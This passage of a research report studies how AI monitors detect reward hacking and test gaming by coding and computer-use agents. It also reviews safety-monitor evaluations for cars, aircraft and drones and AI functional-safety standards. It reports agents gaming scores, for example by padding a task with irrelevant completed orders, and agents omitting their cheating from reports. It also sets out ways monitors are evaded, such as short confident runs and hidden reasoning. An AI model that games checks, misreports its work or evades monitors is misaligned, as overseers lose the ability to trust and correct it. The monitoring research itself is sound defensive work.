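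The main comparison used 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, including 14 attempts at gaming, 35 honest failures and nine honest successes. The monitors were the same Llama model and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both received the task, the report, a log of every action, and a summary of how each action had changed the list and the completion marks. A narrow prompt defined gaming as the two known manipulations, and a broad prompt defined it as any action that raised the score without real progress.

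| Monitor | Gaming attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, narrow prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, broad prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0.64 |
| Gemini, narrow prompt | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.84 |
| Gemini, broad prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.98 |

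The AUROC compares gaming attempts with the 29 honest failures whose score exceeded their real progress. The Llama monitor flagged far too much with one prompt and missed most of the gaming with the other. Gemini rarely raised false alarms with either prompt, but with only 14 attempts to detect, its AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.93. The two models differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability.

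Another of the studies provided many more honest runs, by a smaller agent. Given the narrow prompt and the summary of changes, the Llama monitor flagged 77 of 162 honest failures (48%) and 39 of 113 honest successes (35%). Ordinary work seems to have triggered these alarms. Inflated scores could not explain them, because 160 of the 162 failures had a score below the agent's real progress.

The agent attempted a known form of gaming only four times in that study. Even if the monitor had caught all four, they would have made up 3% of its alarms on these runs. Four attempts are also too few to measure how well the monitor detects gaming, and only one honest failure had an inflated score to compare them with.

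### What the monitor understands

The two fixed rules beat every model because Kezendirane wrote them to match the known manipulations. They failed on a manipulation not named in the rules or the prompts. In that manipulation, an agent that has completed two of four required orders can raise its score from 50% to 67% by adding and completing two irrelevant orders.

Kezendirane scripted 25 runs of this kind and 25 honest failures with the same number of unfinished orders. Gemini, the monitor, flagged none of the 25 manipulated runs, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. It treated these orders as a sign that the task was incomplete, even when the prompt defined gaming by its effect on the score.

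When Llama read the log without the summary of changes, it flagged all 25 manipulated runs and none of the honest ones, but every one of its explanations falsely claimed that the agent had removed required orders. These alarms can still be useful, but a reviewer who checked the explanation would find no such removal and might dismiss the alarm. With the summary, Llama also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs. All the manipulated runs came from one script, so they show how the monitors handled one unfamiliar trick, not how often they would miss others.

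Detection also depends on what information the monitor is given. The *EvilGenie* judges were given the problem and the code but not the tests. Both cases that GPT-5 missed involved a problem with an incorrect test, where code written to satisfy that test could look like an honest mistake. In the rubric-based training described earlier, a monitor that checked answers one at a time missed habits that became suspicious only as they spread across answers.

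Judges can also rely on superficial cues. Kezendirane cites a study by Laksh Advani of agents that falsely claimed success, in which model judges responded to confident closing language and the number of actions instead of checking what the agent had changed. No judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on one benchmark or 0.54 on another. Zhong and colleagues found that judges did much worse on large software projects than on contest problems. A second model therefore adds information about the intended task only as far as it can work out what the task requires and whether the agent's actions achieved it.

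### When the reasoning is visible

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can include a plan to cheat that they leave out of the final report. In the experiment by Ozer and Nti, agents recognised the contradictory test in their reasoning in 97% of cheating attempts, but explained it clearly in only 30% of the reports. A monitor that read the reasoning would have had much better evidence than one that read only the reports, although recognising a conflict is not in itself a sign of cheating.

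In AISI's hacking tests, the models' reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 sets how much reasoning it writes before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the action that broke the rules. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could weaken this kind of monitoring: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase the second. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. AISI's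 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Confessions depend less on visible reasoning. OpenAI found that they still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought before its main answer. Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can still draw on the internal activations from its original answer, which a separate monitor usually cannot see. They have not yet tested whether this access makes a model report more accurately on its own work than on another model's.

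Barak and colleagues first compared the two sources on OpenAI's existing monitoring tests. A monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases. Many of those tests check whether a hint or bias influenced an answer, which a confession about broken instructions need not mention. The researchers expect gaming to be a fairer test.

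## From false alarms and misses to exposure to hazards

A monitor that detects gaming reduces people's exposure to it only if someone acts on the alarm in time and the action prevents the harm. A monitor with a good detection rate can lose most of its value in those later steps, especially when gaming is rare.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs a coding agent for 100,000 episodes, and the agent games the tests in 0.5% of them. The monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

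| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 500 | 400 |
| Honest | 99,500 | 4,975 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,375 |

Only 400 of the 5,375 alarms are real, or 7%. There are 199 honest episodes for every gamed one, so even a small share of the honest episodes produces most of the alarms. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

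For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4%.

Now suppose the company's staff have time to review 1,000 alarms and choose them at random. On average they find 74 gamed episodes. The other 426 go through, 100 because the monitor missed them and 326 because nobody reviewed their alarms. Exposure falls by 15%, assuming reviewers recognise every gamed episode they see, although the monitor detects 80% of the gaming. The company could instead block every flagged episode automatically, which would stop all 400 gamed episodes that the monitor detects but also discard 4,975 pieces of honest work.

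### Matching the threshold to the reviewers

A stricter threshold lowers the detection rate but can increase the number of gamed episodes that staff stop. The table below assumes that the scores of gamed and honest episodes follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Their means are set so that the monitor still detects 80% of gamed episodes at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.96.

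| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms | Share that are real | Gamed episodes stopped with up to 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 20,375 | 2% | 23 |
| 5% | 80% | 5,375 | 7% | 74 |
| 1% | 56% | 1,275 | 22% | 220 |
| 0.7% | 51% | 952 | 27% | 255 |
| 0.1% | 27% | 235 | 58% | 135 |

Although the most sensitive setting detects nearly all the gaming, it stops the least. The best setting produces about as many alarms as the staff can review. Reviewing the 1,000 highest-scoring episodes has the same effect, whatever the threshold. But the most conspicuous cases score highest, so this policy could leave well-hidden gaming unreviewed indefinitely. A few random audits of unflagged episodes would at least show how much hidden gaming there is.

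False alarms also cause alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many of them tend to respond more slowly or stop responding. Hospital staff experience it with bedside monitors that sound when the patient is fine. At the original threshold, a reviewer reads about 12 honest episodes for each gamed one. If alarm fatigue leads reviewers to dismiss half of the real alarms too, 1,000 reviews stop 37 gamed episodes instead of 74. The one-half is invented, and the true figure for people who review coding agents could be higher or lower. False alarms about honest failures, which the small monitor in Kezendirane's tests raised very often, are less wasteful than others because they direct the reviewer to work that needs fixing.

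### What a monitor gains and what it costs

Detection and false-alarm rates leave out what happens after the alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that include it. They score everything that follows an output in two ways: a safety return S, which is low if an accident follows, and a mission return M, which is high if the system gets its job done. They then compare the learned component alone (f), the component with its monitor (f, m), and a perfect component (f*):

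- safety gain = average of S(f, m) − S(f)
- residual hazard = average of S(f*) − S(f, m)
- availability cost = average of M(f) − M(f, m)

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the hazard that remains. Together they equal the component's hazard without a monitor. Availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor.

In the simplest version, an unflagged error scores 0 for safety, a wrongly rejected output scores 0 for the mission, and everything else scores 1. If the company blocks every flagged episode, the safety gain is 400/100,000, or 0.004, the residual hazard is 0.001, and the availability cost is about 0.05. If staff review 1,000 random alarms and let the rest through, the safety gain drops to 0.0007 and the residual hazard rises to 0.0043, but hardly any legitimate work is lost.

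Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated car. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its object detector finds a person in a danger zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear too suddenly to be plausible. The team ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and evaluated the monitor in two ways.

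| What the returns measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the object detector, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and time the car spends moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the first evaluation, the monitor caught three quarters of the detector's errors and rarely interfered. In the second, it prevented about four of eight accidents but cut the car's driving time by 80%. The results differ largely because a single alarm in the second evaluation stopped the car for the rest of the run. Each run had 220 images, so if each image had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 89% of runs would include at least one. The second evaluation also simplified driving, since the simulated car stopped instantly.

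Error rates per image are therefore a poor guide to accidents unless someone also models how the system responds to each alarm. The same group later tested a perfect OOD detector and found a similar gap one step earlier, between recognising unfamiliar images and catching errors.

### A better driver and a weaker monitor

The value of a monitor also depends on which errors the learned component makes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested what happens when those errors change. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network, the controller, to drive a simulated car, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It contained no machine learning and used a laser sensor that the controller did not have. It applied the brakes when the car got too close to an obstacle for its speed.

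The team drove each version of the controller through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the recorded runs and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. Its coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, so

crashes per km with the monitor = crashes per km without it × (1 − coverage).

| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
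|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stage 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Stage 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Stage 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Stage 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavy traffic, further training cut the controller's own crashes by 26%, but the car with its monitor crashed 18% more often than before. Averaged over four traffic conditions, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed the monitor's coverage was unchanged would have predicted 0.107.

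Suppose, for example, that the monitor prevents 90% of crashes with obstacles straight ahead but 20% of crashes with vehicles approaching from the side.

| Controller | Hazards ahead | Hazards from the side | Crashes prevented | Coverage | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 20 | 72 + 4 = 76 | 76% | 24 |
| After retraining | 10 | 30 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 38% | 25 |

The new controller causes 60% fewer hazards, but most of those that remain are the kind the monitor handles badly. If retraining had removed hazards ahead and left the others unchanged, coverage would still have fallen, but there would have been fewer crashes. The car becomes less safe only because hazards from the side have become more common. The new controller may cause more of them by entering junctions faster.

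Terrosi and colleagues claim to show that the effect exists, but not how common it is. Their car was very immature and crashed every few kilometres even with the monitor. Their replay method also leaves out crashes that a false alarm might cause, such as a rear-end collision after the car brakes for no reason.

A developer therefore has to test the monitor again with the new model after each round of training. If a developer retrains a coding agent until it stops writing obvious lookup tables, the monitor may detect a smaller share of the agent's gaming than before, because the gaming that remains is subtler. This can happen even if the monitor's alarms aren't used in training, as they weren't for the simulated car.

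### Why failures coincide

It is tempting to test a model and its monitor separately and multiply the results. If the model errs on 1% of tasks and the monitor misses 10% of errors, one task in a thousand goes wrong unnoticed. The correct formula is

P(unnoticed error) = P(model errs) × P(monitor misses | model errs),

where the last term is the monitor's miss rate on the errors that this model really makes. It can be much higher than the miss rate on errors chosen some other way, because the conditions that mislead a model often mislead its monitor too.

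Suppose a tenth of a car's journeys are in fog. In fog, the model makes a dangerous error on 8% of journeys, and the monitor misses 60% of those errors. In clear weather, the figures are 1% and 5%. A developer who tests the monitor by inserting artificial errors into random journeys finds that it misses 10.5% of them. The model errs on 1.7% of journeys overall, so multiplying the two rates gives an unnoticed error on 0.18% of journeys. The true figure is 0.53%, about three times as high, because almost half of the model's errors happen in fog, where the monitor misses most of them. The estimate is too low even though the model and the monitor fail independently within each kind of weather.

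For a coding agent, a vague specification or an incorrect test can have the same effect as the fog. The agent exploits the flaw, and a second model that reads the same specification cannot detect the problem. Both of the GPT-5 judge's misses in *EvilGenie* involved an incorrect test. A shared base model or shared training data can also have this effect. Building the monitor differently helps but does not guarantee independence. The monitor in the driving study used a different sensor and no machine learning, but its coverage still depended on the controller.

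### Certified alarms for computer-use agents

A developer can bound the false-alarm rate in advance, which makes the reviewers' workload predictable. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, did this for an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and fully solved 290. It ended 64 of its 71 failures by claiming success, and it never used the command for declaring failure.

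The monitor uses only the agent's visible behavior. At each step it combines six signals, including the amount of text written, phrases such as "going in circles", and how much the next screen differs from those that followed similar steps in successful runs. It accumulates them over the run with CUSUM, as Koutsoukos's vehicle monitors do.

To set the alarm threshold, the team needs only successful runs that it held back for this purpose. It starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step, a statistical test checks whether the data rule out a false-alarm rate above the chosen bound α, and the procedure keeps the last threshold that passes. With 100 held-back runs and a bound of 10%, for instance, a threshold passes if at most four of them raise an alarm, because a monitor with a true rate above 10% would do that well less than 5% of the time. The result is a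 guarantee that

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α) ≥ 95%,

where the probability is over the random choice of held-back runs. Like the guarantee of conformal prediction, it requires new runs to come from the same source as the old ones. It covers successful runs only, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly.

| Bound on false alarms | Measured false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Median warning before the end, in steps |
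|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 |

These rates come from the runs used to set the threshold. In repeated tests on other runs, the monitor with a 10% bound caught 41% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. An alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34%.

About a fifth of the tasks failed, so at the 10% bound 30 of the 49 alarms (61%) were real. If only 0.5% of runs failed, with the same false-alarm and miss rates, the guarantee would still hold but 3% of alarms would be real.

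Token probabilities, the most common confidence signal for language models, did not improve predictions of failure once run length was taken into account. The team also tested a smaller open agent whose token probabilities the team could read directly. The best score based on this agent's probabilities separated false claims of success from true ones with an AUROC of 0.69, lower than several scores based on behaviour.

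The false-alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger model as its planner without changing the threshold. Successful runs now looked different, so the old guarantee no longer applied. The AUROC also fell from 0.83 to 0.72. Resetting the threshold requires only new successful runs, but someone has to notice that it needs resetting, and companies often change the models inside their agents.

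The study also measured the effects of acting on the alarms. Stopping the agent at each alarm, with a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, reduced its output by 28% but also lowered the share of tasks solved from 80% to 72%, because each false alarm ended a run that would have succeeded. Calling in a stronger model instead worked better. The team retried 70 of the failed tasks. The alarm sounded in 38 of these attempts, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. The team also repeated the 46 successful runs that the alarm had flagged, and eight failed the second time, leaving a net gain of 15 tasks. Some of this gain is luck, because an agent that tries again sometimes succeeds without help. Kumar and colleagues note that chance could account for 13 of the 23 recoveries.

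At the 10% bound, the monitor detected 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involved several programs, but none of the five on media-player and word-processor tasks. The failures it missed were mostly quick and smooth, and ended in a confident claim of success. An agent that writes a lookup table without hesitation might look much the same. Kumar and colleagues studied failures the agent did not intend, but they point out that an agent with a reason to evade the monitor could easily do so, for example by keeping its runs short.

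### Landing an aircraft by camera

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways and counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately or found one that was not there. The network was wrong on 20% of the images.

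They combined three monitors. The first uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and angle are within the range for a normal approach. The second checks whether the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges are within the usual range of the training images. The third is a box monitor of the network's internal numbers, built only from correct detections.

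| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal numbers | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together the three monitors catch 48% of the wrong images, but they also reject 39% of the correct ones. They would catch 51% if they missed errors independently of one another, so very different monitors can come close to independence.

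On images with added noise, blur, fog or glare, the monitor of image statistics often left no residual hazard. Under the strongest noise, it did this by rejecting every image, including the 18% that the network still got right. On moderately frosted images, it caught only 16% of the errors. The monitor of internal numbers did worst where the network was least accurate, and caught 6% of the errors under strong noise. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

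All of these are error rates on a benchmark, and the table doesn't give enough information to work out their effect on accidents. The study evaluated each image separately and involved no flights or simulated landings. An aircraft captures many images during an approach, so rejecting one good image might have no effect, while rejecting a long series could force the pilot to abandon the landing.

Flight tests cannot easily fill that gap. *PASS* (2026), which describes a landing simulator, points out that engineers cannot freely introduce bad visibility, sensor faults and rare failures during a flight, or reproduce them systematically. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another monitor of a network's internal state, which checks for the visual content that a correct answer relies on. The paper leaves integrating this monitor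 into a complete safety system to future work.

### Alarms on simulated and real roads

Driving simulators come closer to measuring harm because researchers can replay the same scene with and without a monitor. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend evaluating a monitor within the system it protects. They describe such replays as a way to count the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. Two studies from 2026 show how a monitor can raise an alarm without changing the outcome.

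*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected faults that make a car fail its mission while it drives safely, for example by skipping a required checkpoint. Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of missions. A monitor that compared the car's current state with the mission detected 41% of the faults and triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, but the success rate was still 44%. A monitor that looked ahead only for driving dangers detected none of the faults. The framework's proposed monitor looks ahead and rejects a command if the mission could no longer succeed afterwards, and it raised the success rate across different routes and faults. The failure of the monitor for driving dangers resembles that of a confidence signal for the visible tests, because it was checking for something other than the task.

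*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulation in which animals cross a road. A rule-based monitor detected the danger and requested braking, but the driving software scored the proposed actions and kept its original plan, which scored higher. The car braked later and still hit the animals. A monitor based on the model's uncertainty never raised an alarm. The paper's proposed system, which overrides the driving plan and holds the brake, avoided the collision. In a second scene, with a pedestrian in the lane, the rule-based monitor's request took effect and the car stopped in time, while the car with the uncertainty monitor hit the pedestrian. These two scenes were selected, so they illustrate how monitors fail but are not evidence of how often.

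In a real accident, too, a system detected a hazard but did not act on it in time. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes how an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking system, and its own system braked only a fraction of a second before the car hit her.

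Ladkin also describes how people can fail as monitors. Tesla intends drivers to supervise its Autopilot system actively, but they have not always done so. In at least two fatal accidents, the car failed to recognise an obstacle, once a truck and once a metal guardrail, and the driver did not react. We cannot estimate the safety gain from individual accidents, because we cannot tell from them how many others a monitor or driver prevented.

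### Whether a safe fallback exists

An alarm is most useful when the system can switch to something safe. A car can often stop, but stopping on a motorway is dangerous, and an aircraft cannot stop at all. Guerin and colleagues studied a case where rejecting a good option causes harm. A drone that no longer knows its position must land in a city, and a network picks out candidate landing zones without roads or buildings. The monitor examines each zone at higher resolution and rejects any where it finds something forbidden. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and parachutes down wherever it is.

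The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when the team scored it on individual candidate landing zones, but about a third when they scored where the drone finally landed. Rejecting a good zone hardly matters if there is another, but otherwise the drone may drift onto a road. In some cases the safety gain was negative, meaning the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

Much research on fallbacks assumes that a safe one exists. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly assumes in its theory that a feasible fallback action exists, and its simulator provides one. It also notes that collision rates in a simulator cannot replace tests in the real setting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews ways to find a fallback when an alarm sounds. One design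 predicts movement over the next few moments and switches to a simpler safety controller if it finds danger. Others use large language models to choose or construct a fallback plan, which adds another learned component that can fail.

If a monitor flags a coding agent's new program, a developer can usually hold it back and easily keep the old one. This fallback helps less when agents take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or deleting a customer's data. The alarm has to come before those actions, so a monitor that examines only the finished work does not reduce exposure to them.

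### What the functional-safety report covers

Engineers who build brakes, industrial robots and other safety-critical equipment follow functional-safety standards, which set out how to show that a safety function will work when needed. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, extends functional safety to AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and the use of AI to design safety functions.

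The table of contents in Standards Australia's *SA TR ISO/IEC 5469:2024* (2024), an identical national edition of the ISO/IEC report, lists reward hacking among the risk factors of AI systems. It has its own heading, next to safe exploration, under problems that arise when a system learns from its environment. The control measures are listed separately, with headings for detection mechanisms for switching, a supervision function that uses constraints to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, and redundancy and diversity. Such constraints can limit the damage from gaming without detecting it, but only if someone can specify the safe limits, which is easier for the speed of a robot arm than for the correctness of a compiler.

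The introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) warns that continuously improving a model undermines its safety tests, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. Terrosi and colleagues found that improving a model also undermines tests of its monitor, even when the monitor has not changed.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Ladkin notes that courts and other outsiders may nevertheless treat it as a statement of good practice. Ladkin also criticises the report for describing an AI system as a model that an algorithm uses to make a prediction. That description does not fit a controller that sends commands directly to an aircraft's engines and control surfaces.

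The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in several parts and will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's page for Part 1, lists that part as a project that began in February 2025. Its planned scope includes requirements for using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI. Part 3 will give examples of application. ISS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Serbian institute's page for Part 3, also lists it as a project. Its voting and comment period closed on 10 April 2026, at the committee stage, which comes well before publication.
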